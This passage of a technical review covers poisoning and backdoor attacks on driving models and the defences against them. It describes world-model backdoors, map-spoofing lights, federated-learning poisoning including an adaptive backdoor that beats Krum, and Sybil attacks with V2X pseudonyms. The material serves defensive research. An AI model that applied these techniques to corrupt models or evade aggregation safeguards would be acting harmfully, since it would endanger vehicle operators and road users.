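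Pooranian and colleagues suggest that an attacker could change labels by intercepting data on its way to the cloud or by compromising labelling software in the car. They also assume that the attacker can alter only data from vehicles the attacker controls. Flipping 30% of the labels would then require control of roughly 30% of the labelled data, which a large fleet might have but a single driver would not.

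### Backdoors in models that forecast traffic

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 works, discusses two attacks on models that predict what will happen around a car. Both alter what the model learns to predict from its observations.

The attack by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues targets models that predict the paths of nearby vehicles. In Argoverse, one of the two datasets they use, a model observes two seconds of movement and predicts the next three. The attackers slightly change the past movement of the vehicle closest to the automated car, and this change acts as the trigger. They replace the vehicle's real future path with a harmful one, such as a turn towards the automated car. They also bend the lanes on the map to follow the new path, so an annotator would see a vehicle driving normally along a curved road.

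The trigger counted as working if it made the average error at least a metre larger than a clean model's, which is easier than making the forecast follow the exact path the attacker chose. With 5% of the training samples altered, the trigger worked in 91.1% of cases on HiVT, the most accurate of the four models tested on this dataset. The attackers had prepared the samples on a different model. On unaltered data, HiVT's error rose by less than half a metre in 95.3% of cases, so the damage was hard to notice.

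The attackers had selected the samples that would influence training most, which requires access to the whole dataset. When they chose samples at random, success fell only to 86.1% on HiVT, but on another model, LaneGCN, it fell from 89.2% to 70.7%. Careful selection from half the dataset also achieved 86.1% on HiVT, but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy more. A supplier who knows only its own data is therefore still dangerous, though less so than the headline result suggests. The supplier would have to deliver complete scenes, including the road layout, because the attack involves bending the lanes on the map, which a car driving strangely past someone else's cameras could not do.

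A more recent attack needs less control over the scene. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) poisoned a world model, here a network that takes a few frames of video and predicts the next ones. Each training example had four input frames and four frames to predict. The researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the input frames and left the other four unchanged. Those still showed an empty road, so the model learned to predict that such riders vanish.

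This kind of training uses the later frames as the correct answer, so no annotator has to label the rider. A supplier of video clips could make the edits without access to the buyer's systems. The team edited about 1,500 frames for the strongest version of the attack.

| | Clean training | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from the whole forecast | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
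| Planned path continues when it should yield | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| Both in the same case | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

Shuai and colleagues trained a separate module to plan the car's path from the world model's internal representation. They used only clean driving data, but the module still inherited the world model's error. A company could therefore buy a poisoned world model, train its own planner on clean data and still end up with the backdoor. The usual quality scores did not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on ordinary scenes.

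The tests did not involve driving a car, so nobody knows how often the error would cause a collision or whether radar would have detected the rider. The researchers used one open-source system and one trigger. Their appendix lists only 14 triggered validation clips for the weaker attack and 28 for the stronger one. If the percentages come from those clips, one clip changes the stronger result by 3.6 percentage points. The effect is too large to be due to sampling chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

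The backdoors required poisoning 2.5 to 5% of the data, while flipping labels and thinning out shapes required poisoning 10 to 50%. One likely reason is that a general attack has to outweigh clean examples of the same thing, while a backdoor concerns a situation that rarely occurs in the clean data, so very few examples contradict it.

### Maps built from many cars

Many automated cars use a high-definition (HD) map, which records the positions of lane edges, signs and traffic lights to within about 10 to 20 centimetres. Survey vehicles that can measure this precisely are too expensive to send everywhere whenever a road changes. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative in which ordinary cars detect lane edges and signs with their own sensors and upload the results. A server combines these observations, compares them with the stored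 map and sends any changes back to the fleet.

Wijaya and colleagues consider reliability a major concern with this method even without an attacker, because the accuracy of ordinary cars' sensors varies. Some of the schemes they review recruit cars based on how much the operator trusts them. That can exclude a dishonest contributor, but it does not help when someone feeds false input to an honest contributor's car.

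*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines MapTR and VectorMapNet, two models that map a car's surroundings from its six cameras. Both tend to draw roads as symmetrical. The models were tested, without any interference with the cameras, on 100 scenes where one edge of the road turned away while the other stayed fairly straight, such as forks. VectorMapNet's map looked symmetrical in 60 of them. The paper gives both 31 and 35 as the figure for MapTR.

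A bright light or a printed pattern beside the road made the error more likely. In tests on recorded driving data, the attacks reduced a standard measure of map accuracy by up to 9.9%. In up to 44% of the targeted scenes, the turn disappeared from the map and the car could no longer plan its route. Other attacks made a turn appear too early, and up to 27% of planned paths then crossed the real edge of the road. In tests with a car, the team also caused mapping errors at five real locations.

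These results cover only one car's map and planned path. Lou and colleagues warn that if such a car uploaded its flawed map, it could mislead every vehicle that relies on the shared map. Their warning is an inference, and whether it is correct depends largely on how the server combines reports.

Suppose the server changes a road edge when at least three of five passing cars report the same change. If each car has an independent 5% chance of reporting a particular false edge, the server will accept that edge only about 0.1% of the time. But a light that an attacker places at the roadside affects every passing car. If it gives each car an 80% chance of making the mistake, the server will accept the false edge 94% of the time, even though all five cars report what they detect. The same problem can arise without an attacker if the whole fleet uses a model that mistakes certain forks for straight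 roads. Cars that use different mapping models would give the server better evidence.

The false edge stays on the map after the attacker removes the light, until enough cars have reported the fork again. This could take longer if cars consult the stored map whenever their camera images are unclear, because their reports would then help confirm the error. Requiring more reports before each change would protect somewhat against a brief deception, but it would also delay real changes. If two suitable cars a day use a quiet road, requiring ten reports leaves a new lane closure off the map for five days.

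### Retraining loops

Operators who retrain regularly usually collect only the events that seem most useful, such as hard braking or scenes that confused the current model. This can give a supplier far more influence than its share of the recordings suggests. Suppose a fleet records a million clips a month and the operator trains on the 2,000 that its model finds hardest. A supplier who adds 100 clips designed to confuse the model contributes 0.01% of the recordings. If the operator selects all 100, they make up 5% of the training set, the larger share in the experiment with the vanishing rider.

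Poisoning may not require the supplier to edit any data. A few drivers could brake hard at the same junction every day until a model learned that the junction was dangerous. An attacker could also manipulate honest cars at decision time by sending them false objects. The cars would brake unnecessarily and upload accurate recordings of the braking, which would then poison the training data.

A model can prolong an error by labelling its own training data. In the braking example, the two false labels raised the threshold to 4.5 m/s². Suppose the same 20 stops occur the next month with no false records, but the insurer lets the current model label them. It labels the stop at 4.1 m/s² as routine. The routine average becomes 2.19 m/s² and the emergency average 6.21 m/s², so the new threshold is about 4.2 m/s². The stop is still below the threshold, so the following month's result will be the same.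 Even with the attacker gone, the threshold will not return to 4 m/s² until someone labels that stop independently.

Safety interventions can cause a similar error unintentionally. Suppose an automated car plans to continue through a junction, a safety driver brakes, and no accident follows. If the record pairs the plan to continue with the safe outcome, the next model may learn that continuing was safe. To avoid this, the operator has to record both the action the car planned and the action it took. The world-model review by Wang and colleagues cites a simulation study in which the choice of which action to record affected what a robot learned. The review found little evidence on whether systems remain safe through repeated updates. Most relevant studies measured how well a model kept its earlier skills, but a model can keep its average performance and still lose its ability to handle a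 rare hazard.

### Defences for stored data

#### Provenance records

A provenance record states who supplied a piece of data, which device and software produced it, how each company processed it, and which models later used it. If an operator learns that a supplier has sold doctored clips, it can use the record to find every copy and every affected model. Without the record, it might have to discard the whole archive. Engineers have to preserve the record whenever they crop, merge or augment the data. A record that identifies a car may also identify its driver. Provenance does not establish that the data is true, since the edited video of the rider could have an accurate history from the moment the supplier delivered it.

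#### Sanitisation

Sanitisation means removing, correcting or limiting the influence of suspicious records before or during training. Its main drawback is the loss of rare but true events, which also look suspicious. Suppose an archive has 100,000 clips, of which 100 are false and another 100 show real wrong-way drivers. A filter removes the 1,000 clips that differ most from the rest, including 80 of the false ones and 90 of the wrong-way drivers. The archive loses only 1% of its clips but 90% of its examples of a deadly hazard. An ordinary test would probably not reveal the loss, because wrong-way drivers are rare in the test data too. Reviewing the removed clips by hand, at three minutes each, would take 50 hours, and a skilful forgery may still pass.

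Filters also work less well against poison that resembles normal data. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tried a defence that limits how far unusual records can move the model's parameters and adds noise. It reduced the success of their attack by only 2.6 percentage points on one model and 4.6 on another. This kind of limit could also make it harder for the model to learn from a recording of a real wrong-way driver, which may produce an unusually large change during training. For some altered records, no filter could work, as the example of the two brakes showed.

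#### Held-out tests

A held-out test measures a model on data not used in training. If the operator sets aside a random tenth of a poisoned archive for the test, it will contain about a tenth of the poisoned records, and the model may score higher for having learned the false pattern. The test data should therefore come from a trusted source, such as recordings from the operator's own cars, although these are expensive to collect and cover fewer places.

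Clean test data reveals a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. Operators can improve their chances of finding one by testing for a whole type of failure. For a world model, they could insert many kinds of road user into ordinary scenes and check that each remains in the forecast. In the vanishing-rider experiment, the poisoned model also lost a rider in blue clothes in 34.2% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%. A clean model lost the yellow-helmeted rider in 18.8%. The paper gives no clean-model figures for the other two, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that testers could notice a problem without guessing the exact trigger. Each additional type of object or road condition makes the test larger, and an attacker may choose something the testers did not include.

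#### Training on separate partitions

The operator can also divide the data into partitions, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. Suppose seven of nine models recognise a stop sign. An attacker who changes two of those seven votes still loses by five to four, and has to corrupt a third model to win. The operator has to keep each supplier's data within one partition, because if the records are distributed at random, one supplier's poisoned data can reach all nine models.

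Voting requires nine models instead of one, and each learns from only a ninth of the data, which is a greater disadvantage for rare events. If only one supplier operates where horse-drawn carts use the road, only one model will learn to recognise them. The other eight may outvote it, just as they would if it had learned something false. The operator could have someone confirm the recordings of carts and then add them to every partition. But their supplier would then influence all nine models, so the operator would need good reason to trust the confirmation.

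## Model updates sent by vehicles

In federated learning, the recordings stay in the car, and the operator receives only a model update, which is a list of numbers the car computed from them. The operator therefore can't inspect the recordings, as it could if it had bought them.

### A round of federated learning

Google researchers introduced the method for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). At the start of a round, the server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them the current model. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns the changed parameters. The server then averages them, giving more weight to devices with more data:

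w_new = (n₁ × w₁ + n₂ × w₂ + … + n_K × w_K) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Here w₁ is the list of parameters after training on the first device, and n₁ is the number of training examples on that device. Suppose a parameter starts the round at 2.0. Three cars with 100, 100 and 300 examples change it to 2.2, 2.4 and 2.1. The new value is (100 × 2.2 + 100 × 2.4 + 300 × 2.1) ÷ 500 = 2.18. The cars could also send only the changes, called model updates, which are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. Their weighted average is 0.18.

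The method suits data that is too private or too bulky to upload. According to *FedWM-Guard* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026), it also suits driving because the most important events, such as near misses and unusual roadworks, are rare and scattered across many vehicles.

However, the operator has to judge each update without the data behind it. One of the small image networks in the Google paper has 1,663,370 parameters, and nobody could tell from reading that many changes that a cyclist was missing from the training images. Each car also reports its own number of examples. If the first car in the example claimed 10,000 instead of 100, its weight would rise from 20% to 96%. McMahan and colleagues knew that some devices might send corrupted updates, but left the problem out of their study.

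A dishonest participant can poison the model by training normally on false data or by writing arbitrary numbers into the update. The second method is more flexible because an attacker can always compute the update that false data would produce and then change it further.

### Why a plain average is fragile

Suppose five cars with equal amounts of data send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 for one parameter. The average is 10.8, although four of the five cars sent values close to 1. The median is 1.0.

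The fifth car can set the average to any value. The other four updates add up to 4, so it can send −19 to make the average −3. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that one participant can do the same to any weighted average that gives every participant nonzero weight. In this field, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything. The paper's attacker knows everyone else's updates, but an attacker who knows only that honest updates are usually near 1 could bring the average almost as close to its target.

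An attacker can use this to plant a backdoor. The car trains on images that contain the trigger, then multiplies its update so that the backdoor survives averaging with the honest updates. The server can prevent the simplest version of this attack by limiting the size of each update. If it reduces the update of 50 to 2, the average in the example falls to 1.2.

Updates of ordinary size can still do damage. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, divided images of handwritten digits among 40 simulated machines and reversed the labels on two of them, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. The two machines then trained normally. When the machines' updates were averaged, the model's accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 88.0% without the reversed labels. Using the median instead of the average raised it to 87.2%.

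### Four ways to combine updates

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the effect of a minority of cars. For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median sorts the values the cars sent and keeps the middle one. It doesn't require an estimate of how many cars are dishonest.

The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately, removing the k largest and k smallest values and averaging the rest. With k = 1, the five updates above leave 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, whose average is 1.03. The operator must set k to at least the number of dishonest cars, or some false values remain, but setting it too high discards honest values. Yin and colleagues found that the trimmed mean has a better theoretical guarantee than the median when each machine has little data, but only if extreme values are rare among the honest updates.

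Rules that treat parameters separately can let many small errors add up. If an attacker shifts each of 10,000 parameters by 0.1, the model as a whole moves by 10 (0.1 × √10,000). *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, under weak assumptions about the honest updates, the worst-case error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is nearly 1,300 for a network with 1.66 million parameters. The best known methods avoid this growth.

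Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates instead. It works in three steps:

1. The operator assumes that at most f of the n participants are dishonest.
2. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 closest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them.
3. The update with the lowest total becomes the new model's only update.

In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so Krum compares each update with its two nearest neighbours. The total squared distance is 0.02 for the update of 0.9, 0.01 for each update of 1.0, and about 4,792 for the update of 50, so Krum selects 1.0. If Krum counted the distances to all the updates, two dishonest cars could cooperate. One would send an extreme value to shift the average, and the other would send the shifted average, which Krum would select because it has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates.

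Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so it covers up to 48 dishonest participants in 100. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that reaches the theoretical maximum of just under half. The guarantee weakens long before that limit. In *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), the possible error of a similar variant is proportional to 6 × (1 + f ÷ (n − 2f)). For 100 participants, this factor is 6.75 with ten dishonest, 18 with 40 and 153 with 49.

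FLTrust uses a trusted reference. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the operator collect a small clean dataset and compute its own update from it in every round. The server then processes each car's update as follows:

1. It calculates the cosine of the angle between the car's update and its own. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposite directions.
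2. It uses this number as the car's trust score, but replaces negative scores with 0.
3. It stretches or shrinks the car's update to the same length as its own.
4. It averages the resized updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). One car sends (0.8, 0.6) and gets a score of 0.8. Another sends (6, 8), which is ten times as long as the server's update, so the server shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8) and gives it a score of 0.6. A third sends (−50, 0) and gets a score of 0, so it has no effect. The average weighted by score is about (0.71, 0.69).

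| Rule | Result for 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 | Dishonest share tolerated | What the operator must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.8 | None | Nothing |
| Coordinate median | 1.0 | Less than half | Nothing |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | Less than half, and no more than the share trimmed at each end | An upper limit on dishonest participants |
| Krum | 1.0 | Just under half | An upper limit on dishonest participants |
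| FLTrust | 1.0, if the server's own update is 1.0 | Up to 60% in tests | A small trusted dataset |

The first three robust rules need an honest majority because they use only the updates. If three cars send 50 and two send 1.0, the server cannot tell which group is sending false updates. FLTrust does not need an honest majority because it checks the updates against trusted examples. Cao and colleagues report that, with fewer than 100 trusted examples and 60% of participants dishonest, a digit-recognition model trained with FLTrust had the same 4% error rate as one trained by plain averaging without an attack.

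Honest cars have to be the majority in each round, not just in the whole fleet. If 30% of a fleet is dishonest and the server picks ten cars at random, at least half of those ten will be dishonest in about 15% of rounds. If it picks 100 cars, this will almost never happen.

### Staying inside the accepted range

An attacker who sends plausible values can still influence the result under all of these rules. Suppose nine honest cars send updates spread evenly from −0.4 to 0.4, so their median is 0. Two dishonest cars both send 0.4, the same as the highest honest value. The median of all eleven updates is then 0.1, while the plain average is about 0.07, so this attack shifts the median slightly more than the average.

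A single shift of 0.1 is harmless, but the attacker can repeat it in every round. Training on honest cars' data usually counteracts the shift, because the error on that data grows as the parameter drifts. This correction is much weaker if the parameter affects only a situation that honest cars hardly ever record, such as a backdoor's trigger.

McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, automated this kind of attack. Their attacker doesn't know which rule the server uses. After each round, it checks the new shared model for signs that its last update was included. It makes the next update more like the current model if it finds few signs, and puts more effort into the backdoor if it finds many.

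The experiments used ten participants, one of them malicious, who all took part in every round. They trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing or on small photographs. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. The table shows how often the trigger worked at the end of training.

| Rule | Clothing, ordinary backdoor | Clothing, adaptive | Photographs, ordinary backdoor | Photographs, adaptive |
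|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.2% | – | 50.6% | – |
| Median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |

Krum and Multi-Krum were the best of these rules against the ordinary backdoor and the worst against the adaptive one. Because Krum selects a single update, an attacker whose update looks typical enough to be selected controls the whole round. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates, has the same weakness to a lesser degree. The median and the trimmed mean combine values from many participants, which limits the attacker's influence and makes it harder for the attacker to tell whether an update was included.

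The attack's success also depended on how the attacker measured similarity. On the photographs, the attack on Krum succeeded 2.5% of the time with one measure (cosine similarity) and 100% of the time with the two others. An attacker who didn't know the server's rule might therefore choose a poor measure, although one measure worked reasonably well against most rules. Krum also reduced accuracy on normal photographs. Under the ordinary attack, its model classified 47.9% of them correctly, compared with 62.1% for plain averaging.

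### Honest vehicles that look like attackers

Suppose 97 cars drive on dry roads and three drive in snow. For one parameter, the dry-road cars send values near 0 and the snow cars send 1, because the model needs to change to handle snow. A plain average moves the parameter by about 0.03. The median stays near 0, a trimmed mean with k = 5 removes all three snow values, and Krum selects an update from a dry-road car. FLTrust may also give the snow updates little or no weight if the operator collected its trusted data in summer. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works well only if the trusted data is reasonably similar to the participants' data.

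The proof for Krum assumes that all honest participants draw their data from the same source. But McMahan and colleagues describe federated learning as a method for devices whose data differs, where no single user's data represents the whole population. The guarantee is therefore weakest when data differs across devices, which is when federated learning is useful. As with filters that delete recordings of real wrong-way drivers, the model may fail to learn about a rare hazard while its average accuracy barely changes.

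An operator could combine updates from snowy regions separately, so the three cars would no longer be unusual. But a small group is easier to take over, since an attacker would need only two of those three cars for a majority. Delays cause a similar problem. Liu and Papadimitratos point out that when a car trains on an old version of the model, its update differs more from the others. If the server tolerates such differences, attackers can pass off malicious updates as late ones.

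### Tests on vehicle tasks

In *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, Mia and Amini (2025) tested 14 rules on traffic-light recognition. They divided images from the LISA traffic-light dataset among 20 simulated vehicles, made five of them malicious, and trained for 200 rounds under each of seven attacks.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Lowest accuracy under any attack |
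|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.7% | 51.3% |
| Median | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| Krum | 98.4% | 84.3% |
| FLTrust | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| CONTRA | 51.2% | 0% |

Plain averaging failed badly under only one of the seven attacks, in which the malicious vehicles enlarged their updates. Its accuracy stayed at or above 98% under the other six. CONTRA, which chooses participants partly by reputation, was less accurate with no attack than plain averaging was under the enlarged-update attack. Operators should therefore test a defence on their own task before using it. These figures measure accuracy on ordinary images, so they don't show whether a backdoor was present. The enlarged-update attack also planted a trigger, which a defence that kept 99% accuracy might still have let through.

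In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025), vehicles learn to recognise attempts to flood the V2X network with messages. The data comes from a simulated network of 100 vehicles, 94 of which have training data. Each vehicle sends its model to its neighbours and averages theirs with its own, without a central server.

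The backdoor made the model accept malicious messages that gave a particular position. When one vehicle trained alone, poisoning 10% of its data made the trigger work 94% of the time. When the vehicles shared models, the attacker had to poison data on 70 of them to reach 90%, and poisoning ten gave an average success rate just over 20%. An attack that only changed labels from malicious to benign also needed many vehicles. The network missed 55% of malicious messages when the attacker changed every such label on 25 well-connected vehicles, and 85% when the attacker did so on 70 vehicles.

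This resilience was shown only for attacked vehicles that trained normally on false data and did not enlarge their updates, so the results do not contradict the proof that one participant can control a plain average.

Demir and colleagues also tested two defences that remove suspicious training examples. The first sorts each vehicle's messages into two clusters and flags messages labelled benign that lie closer to the malicious cluster. At the chosen setting, it caught 78% of the altered examples but flagged 27% of the genuine benign ones. The second, used against the backdoor, removes examples whose reported positions are far from the median. It improved detection of malicious messages by an average of 38.8%. Both methods examine the training data, so they must run inside the vehicle. They can help when an honest owner's car has received false messages, but a dishonest owner can switch them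 off.

Several of the same researchers designed an attack that does not change the labels. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026), the attacker alters 10% of the benign messages on each compromised vehicle, giving them extreme values typical of malicious messages but keeping the label "benign". The model learns to accept those values and later accepts malicious messages that contain them. The attack succeeded more often as the attacker compromised more vehicles, while accuracy on unaltered messages barely changed.

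The proposed defence scores each message labelled benign on five signs of tampering, such as whether its closest neighbours are malicious and whether many messages are nearly identical. It relabels the most suspicious messages and removes some of the others. With this defence, attack success stayed low. The test for near-identical messages works partly because the attack writes the same values into every message it alters. An attacker could vary these values slightly, which the study does not test.

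The paper then treats attack and defence as a game between two players who weigh success against cost. Suppose the attack succeeds 80% of the time without the defence and 20% with it. If attacking costs less than 0.2 on the same scale, the attacker attacks whatever the defender does. If it costs more than 0.8, the attacker never attacks. Between these values, and if the defence costs less than the 0.6 reduction in success that it brings, neither player has a fixed best choice. With an attack cost of 0.5 and a defence cost of 0.3, each player acts half the time:

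probability of attack = defence cost ÷ reduction in success = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

probability of defence = (success without defence − attack cost) ÷ reduction in success = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

According to this model, a defence can discourage attacks without stopping all of them. But real operators rarely know what an attack costs, and the attacker in the game can only attack or do nothing. An attacker who adapts, as in the experiments with the white square, could raise the 20% success rate and change the result.

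### Judging an update by its predictions

FedWM-Guard is a defence for world models meant to avoid the weakness of rules based only on the numbers in an update. Liu and Papadimitratos describe an attack in which compromised vehicles send updates that leave short-term predictions almost unchanged but make an obstacle disappear from predictions several steps ahead, which the car's planner relies on.

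To detect this, the server would apply each update to a copy of the model and run it on hidden test scenes. It would check the short-term error, the difference from a trusted model's longer predictions, violations of safety margins, and disagreement among several models. It would then test the combined model, because updates that are harmless separately could cause an error together.

This three-page poster for a November 2026 conference describes planned tests in the CARLA driving simulator but reports no results, so nobody yet knows how well the attack or the defence works. The defence could require a lot of computation. With 1,000 vehicles and 200 test scenes, the server would have to run 200,000 predictions in every round. The defence could also miss a backdoor if none of the hidden scenes contained anything like its trigger. The poster lists as an open question how to avoid rejecting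 honest vehicles that have recorded rare but important events.

### How strong the attacks are in practice

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that many published attacks are weak in realistic production settings, because an attacker controls only a small share of the participants. This argument is persuasive for large fleets. Suppose an attacker controls 100 cars in a fleet of a million and the server picks 1,000 cars per round. About nine rounds in ten would include none of the attacker's cars. When one is picked, it contributes one update in 1,000, and the server can limit the size of that update. To match the one-in-ten share in McGaughey and colleagues' experiments, the attacker would need 100,000 cars. The attack in those experiments would also be harder to adjust if the attacker took part only occasionally, since most changes in the shared model would come from other vehicles.

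Later tests partly support the sceptics. When a quarter of the vehicles were malicious, plain averaging still performed well at recognising traffic lights under six of seven attacks, and in the simulated V2X network a backdoor on ten vehicles had limited success. But the adaptive attack defeated Krum with a single participant. These experiments had between ten and 100 participants, so they do not show what would happen in a fleet of a million.

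The sceptical argument also depends on attackers having to compromise cars one at a time. A flaw in software that many cars share, or an intruder in the manufacturer's cloud, could affect a large part of the fleet at once. A Sybil attack, in which the attacker invents cars, would have the same effect if the server accepted their updates. Small fleets are more exposed, since 20 compromised lorries are 10% of a fleet of 200. In a large fleet with verified cars and limits on each update, a few dishonest owners probably can't do much damage to the model's overall performance, but a backdoor for a rare situation is harder to rule out.

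For now, the question is mostly theoretical for driving models. Cao and colleagues list commercial uses of federated learning in Google's phone keyboard, credit-risk prediction at the bank WeBank and a drug-discovery project, but none by a carmaker. The vehicle studies described above use stored images or simulated messages for tasks such as recognising traffic lights and detecting malicious V2X messages, and they don't identify a carmaker that trains a driving model with federated learning. The Volkswagen Group programme planned for 2026 uploads images and sensor data, so it is not federated learning.

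### Privacy against inspection

A model update can reveal some private information even if the recordings stay in the car. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple language model whose update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. An update from a car might similarly reveal something about where the car has been.

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Suppose one car's update is 1 and another's is 50, and the two cars agree on a secret random number, 37. The first adds it and sends 38, and the second subtracts it and sends 13. The server adds these to get 51, the correct sum, without access to either update. But this also hides the 50 from defenses such as the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FLTrust, which all need the individual values.

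Multiparty computation can partly reconcile keeping updates private with screening out malicious ones. Each car splits its update among several servers, which apply the aggregation rule together without any of them seeing the whole update. Mia and Amini ran both FLTrust and plain averaging this way and report that the models took longer to reach a stable accuracy. The method also relies on the servers not combining their pieces. If the rule rejects an update, nobody can examine it to learn whether it came from an attacker or from a car driving in snow.

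A less demanding compromise is to hide updates only within groups. The server could divide 1,000 cars at random into 100 groups of ten, learn only each group's sum and take the median of those sums. One car that sends a false update can spoil its group's sum, so an attacker who controls about 7% of the cars will typically spoil half the groups. Yin and colleagues point out the same weakness in an earlier method that grouped machines for statistical reasons. With groups of two, the attacker would need about 29% of the cars, but a sum of two updates gives each driver much less privacy than a sum of ten.

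## Proving who sent the data

Limits on each car's influence protect a fleet only if the operator can tell real, separate cars from invented ones. Cryptography can help, but it can't establish that a report is true. When a car broadcasts the warning "broken-down vehicle 300 metres ahead", the message involves four claims, each of which needs its own support.

| Claim | Safeguard | How the warning can still be false |
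|---|---|---|
| A recognised sender signed it | Digital signature and certificate | The sender is lying or has a faulty sensor |
| Nobody changed it on the way | The same signature | Someone changed the data before the device signed it |
| The device runs approved software | Remote attestation | The software has a fault or receives false input |
| There really is a broken-down vehicle | Evidence from another source | The other source is wrong too |

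*CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a staged attack in which an authenticated sender makes a false report. A car is about to cross a junction while another vehicle blocks its view to the left. The attacker reports a nonexistent car running the red light, which would make the crossing car slow down or stop. Zhang and colleagues point out that authentication on the radio channel does not prevent such an attack, because the attacker has a valid identity.

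### How a signature works

A digital signature uses two related numbers called keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. To sign a message, the sender's software first computes a hash, a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of the message changes. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.

A toy version of the RSA method uses 7 as the private key, 3 as the public key and 33 as a shared number. If the message's hash is 4, the signature is the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33, which is 16. The recipient calculates the remainder when 16³ is divided by 33 and gets 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters the message so that its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4 and the two no longer match. Anyone could work out a private key this small. V2X systems use far larger numbers and a different kind of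 arithmetic, but the private key still creates the signature and the public key still checks it.

The signature check proves only that someone with the private key signed the message. To connect the key with an approved car, the recipient needs a certificate, which is an authority's signed statement that a particular public key belongs to an approved device.

### V2X certificates step by step

The European telecommunications standards body ETSI (2021) divides the work among several authorities. A car's messages depend on them as follows:

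1. **Enrolment.** The manufacturer registers the car's V2X unit, and an enrolment authority gives the unit a long-term certificate, the enrolment credential.
2. **Pseudonyms.** The car uses this credential to request authorization tickets from a different authority. These are short-lived certificates that don't name the car or its owner.
3. **Signing.** The car signs each message with the private key that belongs to its current ticket.
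4. **Verification.** The receiving vehicle checks the signature, the ticket's dates and permissions, and the issuing authority's own certificate. It follows the signatures up to a root authority and checks that this root is on a list of trusted ones.
5. **Revocation.** If a car sends false messages, an authority can withdraw its right to take part.

The permissions prevent an ordinary car from signing as an ambulance. The receiving vehicle also has to check the time and place in the message, because someone could record a genuine warning and rebroadcast it an hour later with its signature intact.

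### Why cars use pseudonyms

If a car signed every message with the same certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it from home to work. Leaving out the driver's name would not be enough to hide who they are, because location can identify a person who travels regularly, according to an opinion from European data-protection authorities cited in *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures* (Wille, Skytterholm and Meland, 2025). ISO/TC 204's *EU CCMS Security Policy*, a summary of the European rules, therefore lists short-lived pseudonyms as a requirement for routine V2X messages.

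Changing pseudonyms hides little on an empty road. A car at 90 km/h that sends ten messages a second moves 2.5 metres between messages. If one pseudonym disappears and another appears 2.5 metres further on, an observer can easily link the two. Changing pseudonyms hides the car better in dense traffic or after a pause in sending.

A car may hold several valid tickets at once so that it can switch between them, which makes a Sybil attack possible with genuine certificates. Suppose three honest cars report a clear lane, and one dishonest car uses five tickets to report an obstacle. The receiving vehicle gets five properly signed reports against three. It can't tell that the five came from one car, because the tickets are designed to hide that connection. An authority could instead issue tickets that are valid one at a time, but they would then change on a fixed schedule, and a driver who was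 being followed could not change early.

### Reporting and revoking dishonest senders

There must be a way to take certificates away from a car that keeps sending false messages. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026) defines a misbehaving sender as one that sends false or misleading messages with valid certificates, whether through a fault or on purpose. A car that detects such a message can report it to a Misbehaviour Authority. The report includes the original message and its certificate, so the authority can verify who signed the message. The reporting car signs the report with its own pseudonym and encrypts it.

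This process does not protect the car that received the false message. The car might not send its report until it connects to home Wi-Fi, a charging station or a garage's diagnostic system, and it doesn't wait for a decision on the report. Asavisanu and colleagues add that manual review by an authority is slow, and that the sender can keep misleading other vehicles in the meantime. They propose excluding senders faster, based on votes from other cars.

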